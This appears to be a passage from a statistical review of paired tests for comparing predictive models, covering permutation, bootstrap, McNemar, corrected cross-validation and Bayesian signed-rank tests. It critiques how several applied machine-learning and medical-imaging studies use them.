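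The permutation test also assumes symmetry, but in large samples it is much less sensitive to violations than the signed-rank test. This is because it uses the mean, which still centres on zero when the two models have equal average losses, and the random flips give approximately the right spread. Both research groups found that its false-positive rate was close to 5%. It can also test other statistics, such as a difference in AUC, by randomly swapping the two models' predictions for each case.

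The **paired bootstrap** draws n cases at random with replacement from the n observed, recalculates the mean difference, and repeats this thousands of times. To get a p-value, it shifts these means to centre on zero and finds the proportion at least as extreme as the observed mean. It doesn't assume symmetry, but the sample must be large enough to represent the population. In the 2019 simulations with 50 topics, its false-positive rate was 5.9% at the 5% level and 1.4% at the 1% level, and it improved with more topics. Parapar and colleagues instead found far too few rejections, which they called surprising. The bootstrap's main advantage is that the same resampling gives a confidence interval for the size of the difference.

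### The tests in language-model evaluation

The evalci library by Chandrahas applies these methods to language models. Its input is a table with one score for each model on each test item. For paired scores it offers the sign-flip permutation test, the shifted bootstrap and McNemar's test, but not the signed-rank test. With up to 12 items, the permutation test checks every sign pattern instead of sampling them. Each comparison also returns a bootstrap confidence interval for the mean difference. In one example with 1,319 items, the difference is 3.4 percentage points, with an interval from .5 to 6.3 and p = .025.

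If each answer is either right or wrong, the signed-rank test reduces to McNemar's test, so leaving out the signed-rank test makes little difference. The omission matters for graded scores, where the differences can be skewed.

Chandrahas used the library to reanalyse a published table of nine models' accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test with 14,042 questions. After a correction for all 36 comparisons, three of the eight gaps between neighbouring models were not significant, each with an adjusted p-value of .065. Only the overall accuracies were public, so the analysis used an unpaired test on reconstructed data. A paired test might well have found all three gaps significant.

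Some language-model researchers still choose the signed-rank test for the reason Urbano criticises. Astrin, Segal and colleagues (*CARE*, 2026) trained a model to suggest replies for counsellors on a crisis chat line in Hebrew and Arabic. They used signed-rank tests to compare it with three general-purpose models, describing the tests as appropriate for "bounded and non-normally distributed evaluation measures". Most of the corrected p-values were approximately zero.

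For some measures the choice of test hardly matters. In Arabic, the new model scored 20.4 on BLEU, a measure of overlap with the counsellor's actual words, and the best of the other models scored 0.9. The Hebrew results are much closer for perplexity, which measures how unexpected a reply is to a language model trained on counsellors' messages. The new model scored 3.34 and the best of the others 3.52, and lower is better. With about 3,000 replies, moderate skew alone could produce a very small p-value.

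The replies also came from only 200 conversations in each language, so the pairs weren't independent, and none of the three tests above would be valid if it treated each reply as a separate case. Astrin and colleagues could use evalci's bootstrap, which resamples whole groups, to resample conversations and report a confidence interval for the mean difference in perplexity.

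## Gene-expression predictors trained and tested on one dataset

A signed-rank test on held-out cases compares two models that have already been trained. It can show that one predicts better than the other, but not that the method used to train the better model would do better again with different training data. This matters a lot in gene-expression studies, which measure the activity of thousands of genes in tissue samples. These studies usually have far more genes than patients, so replacing a few patients can change which genes a model uses. They are also often too small to set aside many patients for testing.

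*Testing the prediction error difference between two predictors* (van de Wiel, Berkhof and van Wieringen, 2009) addresses both problems by splitting one dataset's patients into training and test sets many times and running a signed-rank test on each split.

### Earlier tests on calibration models

Chemists had already been testing paired prediction errors for years. Their calibration models predict a property, such as a substance's concentration, from the light a sample absorbs at hundreds of wavelengths. Chemists build these models by compressing the wavelengths into a few components, and too many components make the predictions noisy. Van der Voet (1994) proposed choosing the number of components with a randomization test on squared errors, the sign-flip permutation test from the previous section.

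Thomas (2003) used non-parametric tests on the errors for individual samples to pick the simplest model whose errors are indistinguishable from those of more complex models. This keeps a few anomalous samples from determining the choice. Cederkvist, Aastveit and Næs (2005) compared several tests of predictive ability.

Thomas's method is still available in software. Eigenvector's *Wilcoxon*, a manual page for a chemometrics toolbox, documents a function that takes the prediction errors of two models and runs a signed-rank test on them. The manual describes the output as the probability that model 2 is better than model 1, which misinterprets the p-value.

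### Fitted models and learning procedures

A fitted model has fixed parameters. A learning procedure is everything that produces those parameters, including the algorithm, the choice of variables and the tuning. Write S for a training sample, and Δ(S) for the difference in expected loss between the models that procedures A and B produce from S. There are then two null hypotheses:

fitted models: Δ(S) = 0 for the training sample actually used

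learning procedures: the average of Δ(S) over all training samples of the same size is 0

Goldstein, Polley and colleagues (2015), in *Testing the Relative Performance of Data Adaptive Prediction Algorithms*, call the first kind of difference conditional and the second marginal. They prefer the conditional difference because users of a prediction model usually care how that particular model will perform in future, as when a hospital chooses between two finished risk models. Researchers who recommend a new algorithm to others need the marginal difference.

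Thas and Jaspers (2024), in *The Probability of Improved Prediction*, make the same distinction for the probability that one model has a smaller loss than the other on a new case. Their conditional version keeps the trained models fixed, and their expected version also averages over training samples. For the eight patients in the first section, the estimate for the fitted model B is 6/8, or .75. The sign test is based on this probability, which can therefore favour one model even when the expected Brier scores are equal, as in the earlier example with a true risk of 15%.

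A test on one held-out set ignores the variation in Δ(S). If σ is the standard deviation of the paired differences and n is the number of test cases, the variance of the observed mean difference over repeated studies is:

Var(Δ(S)) + σ²/n

The signed-rank test and the paired t-test both account only for the second term. Suppose two procedures are equally good on average, Δ(S) has a standard deviation of .01, and σ is .2. With 400 test cases, a t-test at the 5% level is significant in 17% of studies, and with 4,000 cases, in 55%. Nearly all these significant results are correct about the fitted models, which do differ slightly. But they are false positives about the procedures, and a larger test set makes them more common.

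Several things contribute to the first term. The most obvious is the training sample. When one dataset supplies both training and test cases, the random split determines which patients the models learn from. Tuning adds variation because researchers often choose settings by cross-validation, which randomly divides the training data again. Many algorithms also use random numbers directly. A neural network starts from random weights, so training it twice on the same patients with different seeds gives two different models, and a large enough test set will show that one is better.

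A comparison of two procedures also applies to a particular amount of training data. In one of Goldstein and colleagues' simulations, adding eight useless predictors to a two-predictor linear regression raised the expected squared error by about .032 in datasets of 100 cases and by about .003 in datasets of 1,000.

### Many splits and many p-values

Van de Wiel and colleagues compare two procedures as follows:

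1. Randomly divide the patients into a training set and a test set.
2. Train both procedures on the training set.
3. Predict the outcome of every test patient with both models, and calculate the paired residuals.
4. Run a signed-rank test on them and keep the p-value.
5. Repeat with new random splits, and summarise all the p-values in one number.

The two procedures can differ in any way, including which variables they use, and neither has to be a statistical model in the usual sense.

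The summary is needed because a single split can be misleading. Suppose five splits give one-sided p-values of .004, .02, .03, .11 and .38. A researcher who ran only one of them would have a three in five chance of a significant result. *P-values for high-dimensional regression* (2008) calls this dependence on the split a "p-value lottery".

Van de Wiel and colleagues propose two summaries. One is the median p-value, here .03. The other converts each p-value to the z-value with that upper-tail probability and averages the results. The five z-values are 2.65, 2.05, 1.88, 1.23 and .31, and their mean, 1.62, corresponds to p = .052. Treating the splits as five independent studies would give p = .0001, but would count the same patients five times.

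Twice the median of the splits' p-values is a valid p-value, however strongly the splits depend on one another. If the null hypothesis holds in every split, each p-value has a probability of α/2 of being α/2 or less, so the expected share of such splits is also α/2. The median is α/2 or less only if this share is at least one half, which by Markov's inequality has probability at most (α/2)/(1/2) = α. *Generic Machine Learning Inference on Heterogenous Treatment Effects in Randomized Experiments* (2017) uses the same doubled median. For the five splits above, the doubled median is .06.

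Doubling the median p-value is often unnecessary. Eekhout, van de Wiel and Heymans (2017), in *Methods for significance testing of categorical covariates in logistic regression models*, restate the less conservative bound from 2009. If the z-values have a multivariate normal distribution, rejecting whenever the median p-value is below α keeps the false-positive rate below α. Using the average z-value is also safe under this assumption, because its variance is at most 1. Nobody can check the assumption on a single dataset, because it provides only one set of p-values. Eekhout and colleagues checked it by simulation and supply a bootstrap method to check the rule on other data.

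They themselves used the median to handle missing data. They filled in the missing values 100 times, tested each completed dataset and took the median p-value. For the two variables with missing values, the false-positive rate at the 5% level was 1.9% to 3.8% when the method for filling in values ignored the outcome. The rate was 6.5% to 10.4% when the method used the outcome, which tends to make the separate p-values too small.

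If skewed differences make the signed-rank test favour the same model in most splits, the median p-value will be small too, so taking the median doesn't correct this error. Repeated splitting also doesn't fully replace new training samples, because all the training sets come from the same group of patients. If each split trains on half the patients, any two training sets share about half of their members.

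### What the combination costs

As a simple model for comparing the rules, suppose there are many splits and the z-values from any two have a correlation of .5. The table shows how often we would declare a difference under each rule, using one-sided tests.

| Average z-value in one split | One split, p < .05 | Median p < .05 | Twice the median p < .05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (no difference) | 5% | 1.0% | .3% |
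| 1 | 26% | 18% | 9% |
| 2.5 | 80% | 89% | 78% |

The median makes the result more stable, which raises power when a single split would usually detect the difference and lowers it when a single split usually wouldn't. This may explain why van de Wiel and colleagues found in simulations that their method had more power than a single split, while DiCiccio, DiCiccio and Romano (2020), in *Exact tests via multiple data splitting*, showed that multiple splitting may have less.

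The doubled median has a very low false-positive rate because it guards against the worst possible dependence between splits. *Finite Sample Hypothesis Tests for Stacked Estimating Equations* (2019) describes the multi-split method from *P-values for high-dimensional regression* as extremely conservative in practice. Solari and Djordjilović (2021) found something similar in *Multi Split Conformal Prediction* when they combined prediction intervals from 51 splits. Without assumptions, the combined intervals were clearly more conservative than those from a single split. With a mild assumption about the distribution, they were about as wide as single-split intervals, and their widths varied much less.

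*Training and Testing with Multiple Splits* (2025) instead uses a test that accounts for the dependence between splits. In the simple model above, a researcher who knew that the correlation was .5 could lower the threshold for the median z-value from 1.645 to 1.16. This would restore the false-positive rate to 5% and raise the power in the last two rows to 41% and 97%.

Some researchers use each split as a pair instead. In *Condition-Specific LC Retention Time Prediction*, a 2026 study of how long compounds take to pass through a chromatography column, two kinds of model used the same 100 random splits, and the significance tests compared their errors split by split. The problem is that the researcher chooses the number of splits. Running 1,000 would give ten times as many pairs without measuring a single new compound. *Machine-Learning Evaluation of a Magnetostrictive Acoustic-Emission Sensor*,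 also from 2026, reports signed-rank tests on 30 overlapping splits but treats the p-values as exploratory for this reason. (Cross-validation folds have a related problem.)

### Lasso, ridge and methylation

Van de Wiel and colleagues applied their test to genomic data on patients' survival, first comparing lasso with ridge regression. Both methods penalise large coefficients, which lets them fit a model with more genes than patients. Lasso selects a subset of genes by setting many coefficients to exactly zero, while ridge regression shrinks the coefficients but keeps every gene. The subset that lasso selects can change considerably from one training sample to the next, so a single split is a poor basis for comparing the two methods.

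The second application was deciding whether to add methylation markers to a predictor based on gene expression. Methylation is a chemical modification of DNA that can affect how active a gene is. This is like deciding whether to add a biomarker to a risk model, but with many new variables and no single coefficient to test.

A model with two kinds of markers has more to learn, so it may need more patients before the extra markers help. Because each split trains on only some of the patients, the test could miss an improvement that would appear with all of them. One way to investigate this is to plot a learning curve. *Estimation of Predictive Performance in High-Dimensional Data Settings using Learning Curves* (2022) describes how to repeat the random splits at several training sizes, average the performance at each size, and fit a smooth curve that estimates performance at the full sample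 size. If the curves for two procedures cross, which procedure is better depends on how much data the user will have.

### A study of clay strength with one test set

Ankah, Adjei-Yeboah and colleagues (2025), in *Advanced hybrid machine learning models with explainable AI*, ran the signed-rank test on residuals without repeatedly splitting the data. They predicted the residual friction angle of clay soils, which measures the strength clay keeps after it has slid and helps engineers assess landslide risk. They compiled 400 samples from five earlier studies and used 320 for training and 80 for testing.

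The study's version of GrowNet is a set of decision trees (XGBoost) followed by a neural network that corrects the trees' errors. RL-GBM, like XGBoost, adds trees one at a time, and it uses reinforcement learning to adjust the learning rate. The stacking model combines the predictions of four other models.

| Models compared | Mean absolute errors (degrees) | Root-mean-square errors (degrees) | Published statistic | z for 80 pairs |
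|---|---|---|---|---|
| GrowNet and RL-GBM | 1.17 and 1.46 | 1.87 and 2.10 | 805 | 3.9 |
| GrowNet and stacking | 1.17 and 2.14 | 1.87 and 3.04 | 462 | 5.6 |
| RL-GBM and stacking | 1.46 and 2.14 | 2.10 and 3.04 | 658 | 4.6 |

Ankah and colleagues report p < .001 for all three comparisons and conclude that the tests underscore GrowNet's "genuine superiority". They also call its performance stable over "320 random sampling iterations" but don't give the spread. The tests don't appear to use those iterations. With 80 pairs, a rank sum of 805 gives the published p = .0001, so the test almost certainly used one set of 80 test samples.

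The paper gives identical statistics for the root-mean-square error and the mean absolute error in every comparison. But a root-mean-square error is one number for the whole test set, so a signed-rank test on one test set can't compare two of them. It can compare squared errors, but squaring changes the order of the paired differences and usually the rank sums too. Even for the eight patients in the first section, squared and absolute residuals give different rank sums. Three comparisons with 80 pairs are very unlikely to all match exactly, so the paper probably reports one test under two names. If that test used signed residuals, the true angle cancelled out and the p-values give no information about accuracy.

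The test set may also have influenced training. GrowNet's neural network stopped training when its "validation loss" no longer improved, and the version with the best validation result was saved. The paper describes only a training set and a test set. If the 80 test samples were used for validation, GrowNet had an advantage it wouldn't have on new soil.

If the tests did use absolute errors and the test samples were untouched, they would support only the conclusion that this trained GrowNet usually had smaller errors than this trained RL-GBM on soils like those in the dataset. They don't show that GrowNet would do better with another 320 training samples, or even with another seed. GrowNet's average advantage over RL-GBM is 0.29 degrees, in a dataset where the angles range from 5.5 to 39 degrees.

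### Cases that come in groups

The clay p-values also depend on the 80 samples being independent. One of the five source studies covers claystones from the Front Range in Colorado, and samples from the same slope or laboratory are likely to have similar errors. Ankah and colleagues don't mention grouping the samples by site.

The dataset could even contain duplicates. According to the paper's summary of earlier work, two of the five sources used 162 and 262 samples, which together exceed the 400 in the final dataset. If the larger collection reused samples from the smaller one, the same soil might appear in both the training and test sets. The paper describes checking the data against the original publications and removing outliers, but not searching for duplicates.

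The design effect measures how much grouping matters. Suppose the test cases form groups of m, and that the paired differences of two cases in the same group have a correlation of ρ. The sum of one group's differences then has variance mσ² + m(m − 1)ρσ². Dividing by the variance for m independent cases gives:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ

The effective number of cases is the actual number divided by the design effect, which depends on the correlation between the paired differences rather than between one model's errors. If a site is equally hard for both models, the difficulty cancels within each pair. The differences become correlated when one model is consistently better at a site.

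The table applies this to the comparison of GrowNet and RL-GBM. The group sizes and correlations are hypothetical, and dividing z by the square root of the design effect is an approximation for a rank test.

| Grouping of the 80 test samples | ρ | Design effect | Effective number of pairs | Adjusted p-value | False-positive rate without adjustment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0 | 1 | 80 | .0001 | 5% |
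| 16 sites with 5 samples | .1 | 1.4 | 57 | .001 | 10% |
| 16 sites with 5 samples | .3 | 2.2 | 36 | .008 | 19% |
| 8 sites with 10 samples | .5 | 5.5 | 15 | .10 | 40% |

The difference would remain significant under moderate grouping but not under strong grouping. Repeated splits make poor pairs because their differences are correlated. If the differences from 100 splits of one dataset have a correlation of .3, the same formula gives a design effect of 30.7, so they provide about as much information as three independent pairs.

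Observations that are close together in time raise the same issue. *A hybrid ICA-GRU approach for forecasting gold futures price*, a 2026 study, reports a signed-rank test on 557 paired errors from one price series and justifies the test on the grounds that it does not assume normality. But errors on neighbouring days can be correlated, whatever their distribution. *Horizon-Dependent Solar Irradiance Forecasting with Boosted Trees, and Seasonal Baselines* averages the errors within each calendar day before testing, because its measurements are only ten minutes apart. This removes the dependence within a day, but a long cloudy spell could still make errors on successive days correlated.

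For data compiled from several publications, researchers can hold out a whole study at a time. *A dual-track, physics-informed framework for predicting TENG open circuit voltage* does this for triboelectric nanogenerators, small devices that generate electricity from contact and friction. The models predicted the results of each of 20 studies after training on the others, and a one-sided signed-rank test compared their median error on each study with that of a simple baseline. The improvement was significant for voltage (p < .05) but not for current (p between about .2 and .4). The training sets still overlap, so the 20 pairs are not perfectly independent, and other kinds of device could give different results. But the test measures how well the models predict a study that was not in their training data, which is closer to how an engineer would use them.

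## C4.5 decision trees on many datasets, and folds used as datasets

Anyone who recommends a learning procedure should show that it works on more than one dataset. In *Statistical Comparisons of Classifiers over Multiple Data Sets*, Demšar (2006) proposed running two algorithms on every dataset, giving each algorithm one score per dataset, and applying the signed-rank test to the differences in score. Each dataset contributes one pair, so n is the number of datasets, however many cases they contain.

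Demšar's example uses C4.5, an algorithm that builds decision trees. Its parameter m is the smallest number of training cases allowed in a leaf (the end of a branch). A larger m gives a smaller tree that fits less noise. Demšar compared C4.5 with m fixed at 0 against a version that chose m from nine values by cross-validation within the training data. The table gives their AUCs on 14 public datasets.

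| Dataset | AUC, m = 0 | AUC, m tuned | Difference | Rank by size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult (sample) | .763 | .768 | +.005 | 3.5 |
| Breast cancer | .599 | .591 | −.008 | 7 |
| Breast cancer Wisconsin | .954 | .971 | +.017 | 9 |
| Contraceptive method | .628 | .661 | +.033 | 12 |
| Ionosphere | .882 | .888 | +.006 | 5 |
| Iris | .936 | .931 | −.005 | 3.5 |
| Liver disorders | .661 | .668 | +.007 | 6 |
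| Lung cancer | .583 | .583 | 0 | 1.5 |
| Lymphography | .775 | .838 | +.063 | 14 |
| Mushroom | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0 | 1.5 |
| Primary tumour | .940 | .962 | +.022 | 11 |
| Rheumatism | .619 | .666 | +.047 | 13 |
| Voting | .972 | .981 | +.009 | 8 |
| Wine | .957 | .978 | +.021 | 10 |

Demšar splits the ranks of the zero differences evenly between the two sides, which gives rank sums of 93 in favour of tuning and 12 against it. With 14 datasets, the difference is significant at the 5% level if the smaller sum is 21 or less, so he rejects the null hypothesis. Wilcoxon's rule of dropping the zeros leaves 12 datasets and a smaller sum of 6.5. The exact p-value is then .007, so the conclusion is the same.

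With more than two algorithms, Demšar recommends the Friedman test, which ranks the algorithms within each dataset and compares their average ranks. He tried it on four versions of C4.5: the default, one that tuned the parameter m, one that tuned the parameter cf, and one that tuned both. Their average ranks were 3.14, 2.00, 2.89 and 1.96, and the Friedman test was significant. When he compared all six pairs, no two versions differed significantly at the 5% level. When he compared only the tuned versions with the default, both versions that tuned m were significantly better. A researcher therefore has to decide which comparisons matter before looking at the results.

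### Why Demšar preferred it to the t-test

Demšar objects to the paired t-test mainly because it averages differences that may not be comparable. A gain of .02 in AUC might be large on one problem and trivial on another. The signed-rank test assumes only that a bigger difference should count for more. He also notes that the t-test needs roughly normal differences when there are fewer than about 30 datasets, and that normality tests are unlikely to detect non-normality with so few.

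Outliers are the other reason to prefer the signed-rank test. On the 14 datasets, the t-test gives p = .014. If tuning had raised the AUC on the lymphography data to .975 instead of .838, the evidence for tuning would be stronger, but the t-test's p-value would rise to .095 because the outlier inflates the standard error. The signed-rank test would give the same result as before, since that difference already has the highest rank.

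The symmetry assumption still applies. The mean difference in the example is .016 and the median is .008, which suggests some skew. Benavoli and colleagues, including Demšar, say in their tutorial that strict use of the signed-rank test would require testing for symmetry first, but that researchers don't do this in practice.

Demšar also compared the tests on 1,000 random samples of ten datasets from a collection of 40. The signed-rank test rejected the null hypothesis more often than the t-test in almost all comparisons, and he took this as a sign that real results violate the t-test's assumptions. I find this evidence weaker than the argument about outliers. Nobody knows which algorithms truly differ across the population of datasets, so some of the extra rejections could be false positives caused by skew.

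### What a result across datasets supports

The example supports the claim that tuning m tends to improve C4.5 on datasets like these 14. The claim isn't about any particular tree, and tuning may not help on a new dataset, since it made C4.5 worse on two of the 14. Cross-validation within each dataset is not a problem here because the researcher uses it only to estimate a score, and the test measures variation between datasets.

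A conclusion about "datasets like these" depends heavily on how the datasets were chosen. Public repositories are not random samples of the problems people want to solve, and researchers choose which datasets to report. In his simulation, Demšar created larger differences between two algorithms by making the sample more likely to include datasets on which one of them did well.

### Folds in place of datasets

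Some researchers who have only one dataset divide it into cross-validation folds and treat each fold as a dataset. *LCMS-Net* (Menacher, Ward and colleagues, 2026) does this with a neural network that predicts the cause of death from chemical measurements of blood, using 4,282 autopsies in five groups, such as drug intoxication and pneumonia. The paper gives Demšar's formula, with N as the number of datasets, and then uses ten-fold cross-validation "to create the necessary datasets".

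LCMS-Net classified 70.8% of cases correctly, and the group's earlier model classified 65.0% correctly. The p-value of .0010 matches 1/1024, the one-sided p-value when one model does better on all ten folds.

The ten folds come from one dataset, and any two of the ten training sets share eight-ninths of their cases, so the differences between the classifiers are not independent across folds. Demšar's paper rules out tests on individual folds for this reason. The result also can't show that LCMS-Net would do better on other kinds of data, which is what his test was designed to assess.

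LCMS-Net may well be the better model. Menacher and colleagues tested on a quarter of the autopsies, about 1,070 cases, and a gap of almost six percentage points on that many cases would very probably be significant in McNemar's test. They also compared LCMS-Net with another neural network on 236 colon tissue samples. LCMS-Net had an F1-score (a combination of precision and recall) of 97.3%, and the other network had 95.5%. Two datasets are too few for a signed-rank test, but the second is better evidence than ten folds that the advantage carries over to other data.

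### The corrected variance

Nadeau and Bengio proposed a correction for overlapping training sets, which Benavoli and colleagues explain. Suppose the n differences from cross-validation have variance σ² and any two of them have correlation ρ. By the design effect from the previous section, the variance of their mean is:

σ² × (1 + (n − 1)ρ)/n

The correlation also pulls the differences closer together, so the sample variance s² is on average only (1 − ρ)σ². Putting the two together gives:

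Var(mean) ≈ s² × (1/n + ρ/(1 − ρ))

The ordinary t-test uses only the 1/n. Nadeau and Bengio proved that there is no unbiased way to estimate ρ from the fold results, so they suggested setting it to the share of the data in each test set. The second term then becomes the ratio of test cases to training cases:

Var(mean) ≈ s² × (1/n + n_test/n_train)

Benavoli and colleagues apply this correction to two classifiers, naive Bayes and AODE, a more flexible relative. Ten runs of ten-fold cross-validation on the anneal dataset give 100 differences in accuracy, with a mean of 1.94 percentage points in AODE's favour and a standard deviation of 1.58. The ordinary standard error is .158, which would give t = 12.3. The corrected standard error is 1.58 × √(1/100 + 1/9) = .55, which gives t = 3.52 and p = .00065.

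The table shows the effect for common designs. The last column is the false-positive rate of an ordinary t-test at the 5% level when the two procedures are equally good and ρ has the value Nadeau and Bengio suggested.

| Design | Differences | Ordinary standard error | Corrected standard error | False-positive rate without the correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 folds | 5 | .45s | .67s | 14% |
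| 10 folds | 10 | .32s | .46s | 15% |
| 5 folds, repeated 10 times | 50 | .14s | .52s | 59% |
| 10 folds, repeated 10 times | 100 | .10s | .35s | 57% |

Repeating the cross-validation enough times makes the ordinary standard error arbitrarily small, but the corrected standard error for ten folds cannot fall below a third of s.

The correction is a rule of thumb. Nadeau and Bengio worked it out for random splits, whose test sets can overlap, and other researchers later adopted it for folds. It was also made for the t-test. In 2006 Demšar knew of no test for several classifiers on several datasets that could account for this dependence.

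### Five folds are too few

The smallest exact two-sided p-value that n pairs can produce is 2/2ⁿ, which is .0625 for five pairs, as in the first section, .031 for six and .008 for eight. Demšar's paper allows as few as five datasets, and its sign-test table lists five wins out of five as significant at the 5% level, although the exact p-value for that result is also .0625.

Hussain, Al-jumaili and colleagues (2026) ran into this limit in *A scalable solution for multi-symptom disease prediction and lifestyle recommendations*. They trained seven classifiers to predict one of 41 diseases from a list of symptoms, using 4,920 public records and five-fold cross-validation. They then compared naive Bayes with each of the other six.

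| Naive Bayes compared with | Signed-rank p | After Holm's correction | McNemar p | After Holm's correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decision tree | .0625 | .375 | .0048 | .024 |
| Random forest | .0625 | .375 | .0186 | .074 |
| Logistic regression | .125 | .375 | .083 | .250 |
| XGBoost | .3125 | .625 | .156 | .312 |
| Support vector machine | .625 | .625 | .453 | .453 |
| Nearest neighbours | .0625 | .375 | .0012 | .007 |

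Three of the six signed-rank p-values are the smallest that five pairs allow. Holm's correction for multiple comparisons multiplies the smallest p-value by the number of tests, here six, which gives .375. Hussain and colleagues conclude that the differences between folds were too small to reject the null hypothesis, and they note that five folds limit the test's power. But with six comparisons, no difference, however large, can be significant after the correction with fewer than eight pairs.

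McNemar's test doesn't have this limit because it uses the individual records, and it finds two significant differences. But one of its other results looks wrong. Naive Bayes and random forest both have a published accuracy of 99.66%, which on 4,920 records means the same number of errors, so McNemar's test should give p = 1, not .0186.

### Fifty pairs from one dataset

Repeating the cross-validation gets around the lower limit on the p-value but creates a worse problem. *Comparative evaluation of machine learning algorithms for Maize Lethal Necrosis Disease detection* (Wanyonyi, 2026) compared nine classifiers on 7,892 records of maize leaves from Kenya. Five-fold cross-validation, repeated ten times, gives 50 AUCs per classifier, and the study reports signed-rank tests on the cross-validation AUCs. Logistic regression and CatBoost did not differ significantly (p = .546), but most other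 pairs did.

With 50 pairs, the p-value can be as small as 2 × 10⁻¹⁵. But if the differences have a correlation of .2, the design effect is 10.8, and the 50 pairs provide about as much information as five independent ones. An ordinary t of 5 would then correspond to a corrected t of only 1.4.

Wanyonyi also ran bootstrap tests on a separate test set of about 1,600 leaves and found no significant differences among logistic regression, CatBoost and LightGBM, with p-values from .54 to .82. LightGBM, like CatBoost, combines many decision trees. These results don't prove that the three are equally good, but they fit Wanyonyi's conclusion that the leading models perform about equally well.

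The study also used a design closer to Demšar's, holding out one county at a time and training on the others, so each result shows how well a classifier works in a new place. The average AUC was .819 for CatBoost and .816 for logistic regression. The training sets still overlap, but the number of pairs can't exceed the number of counties.

### The Bayesian signed-rank test

Benavoli, Mangili and colleagues (2014) proposed a version of the test that gives probabilities for the hypotheses themselves, in *A Bayesian Wilcoxon signed-rank test based on the Dirichlet process*. The later tutorial adds a region of practical equivalence, a range of differences the researcher considers negligible. For accuracy, it sets this range at one percentage point either way.

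The calculation uses the Walsh averages from the first section:

1. Take the difference in score on each dataset, and add one artificial difference of zero to represent the prior.
2. Give every difference a random weight, so that the weights add up to 1. The artificial difference counts as half an observation on average. (The weights come from a Dirichlet distribution.)
3. Average every pair of differences, and weight each average by the product of its two weights.
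4. Add up the weight of the averages below −1 point, between −1 and +1, and above +1.
5. Repeat this 150,000 times, and count how often each of the three totals is the largest.

The three proportions are the probabilities that the first algorithm is practically better, the two are practically equivalent, and the second is practically better. The order of subtraction determines which end of the scale favours which algorithm. The table compares these probabilities with ordinary signed-rank tests on 54 datasets. J48 implements C4.5, and the grafted version adds branches to the finished tree.

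| First and second algorithm | Signed-rank p | First better | Equivalent | Second better |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naive Bayes and AODE | .000001 | .00 | .10 | .90 |
| AODE and hidden naive Bayes | .654 | .00 | .96 | .04 |
| AODE and J48 | .077 | .91 | .03 | .06 |
| J48 and grafted J48 | < .001 | .00 | 1.00 | .00 |

The last row shows the advantage most clearly. Grafting's effect is highly significant but so small that the two algorithms are equivalent for practical purposes. In the second row, the p-value would be inconclusive, whereas the Bayesian test gives strong evidence of equivalence.

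The Bayesian test still treats the differences as independent, so it is no more suitable for folds than the original. For a single dataset, the tutorial uses a Bayesian t-test with Nadeau and Bengio's correlation. With the tutorial's prior, its probabilities match the p-values of the corrected t-test numerically, but it also gives the probability that the difference between two classifiers lies in a region of practical equivalence. On a hepatitis dataset, for example, AODE was .2 points more accurate than naive Bayes. The corrected t-test gives p = .048, but the probability that the two are practically equivalent is about 1.

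### Objections to the Bayesian version

The width of the region is a judgement. The tutorial calls one percentage point reasonable for classification but says other fields may need a different value. A bigger difficulty is that the same margin applies to every dataset. One point is a third of the errors of a classifier that is 97% accurate, but only a fortieth of the errors of one that is 60% accurate. A fixed margin therefore brings back the problem of comparing differences across datasets, which was Demšar's main reason for avoiding the t-test.

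The prior matters most when there are few datasets. With 54 datasets, moving the prior's artificial difference from zero to either extreme barely changes the results, although the probability that hidden naive Bayes beats grafted J48 ranges from .944 to .961, which crosses a 95% threshold. The test is based on the probability that two randomly chosen differences have a positive sum. When the prior counts as half an observation, it can shift the estimate of this probability by .02 with 54 datasets and by .16 with five.

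The 2014 paper deals with this by computing the result under both extreme priors and giving no verdict if they lead to different decisions. In an example with 20 simulated differences, the probability that the second classifier is better is .76 under one prior and .87 under the other. In the paper's simulations, the ordinary signed-rank test did little better than guessing when the Bayesian test gave no verdict.

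The Bayesian version doesn't assume the differences are symmetric, because it estimates their distribution from the data. But like the original test, it doesn't compare means, so it can still favour the algorithm with the lower average score.

Both versions of the signed-rank test also reduce each dataset to one number, so a difference measured on 50 cases counts as much as one measured on 50,000. Benavoli and colleagues propose a hierarchical model that uses the fold results from every dataset and allows estimates to be more precise on some datasets than others. It relies on Nadeau and Bengio's rule of thumb for the correlation, and its results depend somewhat on the prior for how far an unusual dataset can lie from the rest.

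## Claims of better performance in medical imaging papers

Most medical imaging papers that introduce a model compare average scores on one test set and report no significance test. *False Promises in Medical Imaging AI?* (Christodoulou, Reinke et al., 2025) estimated how often the claims of better performance in such papers could be due to chance.

They reviewed papers from the 2023 conference on Medical Image Computing and Computer-Assisted Intervention (MICCAI), which accepts about 30% of submissions. The sample had 126 papers on classification and 221 on segmentation, where a model outlines a structure such as a tumour. More than 80% of the papers claimed to outperform earlier methods, typically with the best average score in bold type.

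### The probability of a false claim

Christodoulou and colleagues define the probability of a false claim as the probability that the second-ranked model is at least as good as the first, given the published results. It can't exceed .5, because the first model did better on the test set.

For classification, the calculation uses the number of test cases n, the two accuracies, and the share of cases that both models classify correctly, which they call congruence. These give the number of cases that only one model gets right:

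x₁ = n × (accuracy of the first model − congruence)

x₂ = n × (accuracy of the second model − congruence)

The method starts from a flat prior, which treats all splits of the cases as equally likely. It then draws many values for the two underlying shares from a Dirichlet distribution with parameters x₁ + 1, x₂ + 1 and n − x₁ − x₂ + 2, and counts how often the second model's share is larger.

Suppose two models classify 90% and 89% of 500 images correctly, and both are right on 85%. Then only the first is right on 25 images and only the second on 20, and the probability that a claim of better performance for the first model is false is 23%.

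This probability is exactly half the two-sided mid-p value from McNemar's test. A 5% chance of a false claim therefore corresponds to a mid-p value of .10, so the study's threshold is more lenient than the usual one.

The most common score for segmentation is the Dice coefficient, which runs from 0 to 1. It is twice the area shared by the model's outline and the expert's, divided by the sum of the two areas. Here congruence is the correlation between the two models' Dice scores on the same cases, and it is used to calculate the variance of the paired differences. The result equals the one-sided p-value of a paired t-test.

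Papers rarely report congruence, so Christodoulou and colleagues estimated it from other data. They ran five neural-network designs on 12 classification tasks and used the scores of 19 segmentation methods on ten organs. The median congruence was .67 for both classification and segmentation.

| | Classification | Segmentation |
|---|---|---|
| Papers reviewed | 126 | 221 |
| Papers that reported a significance test | 13% | 10% |
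| Median number of test images | 500 | 62 |
| Median difference in performance | .01 (accuracy) | .01 (Dice) |
| Papers with enough information for the estimate | 43 | 131 |
| Probability of a false claim above 5% | 86% of these | 53% of these |
| Probability of a false claim above 30% | 58% of these | 25% of these |

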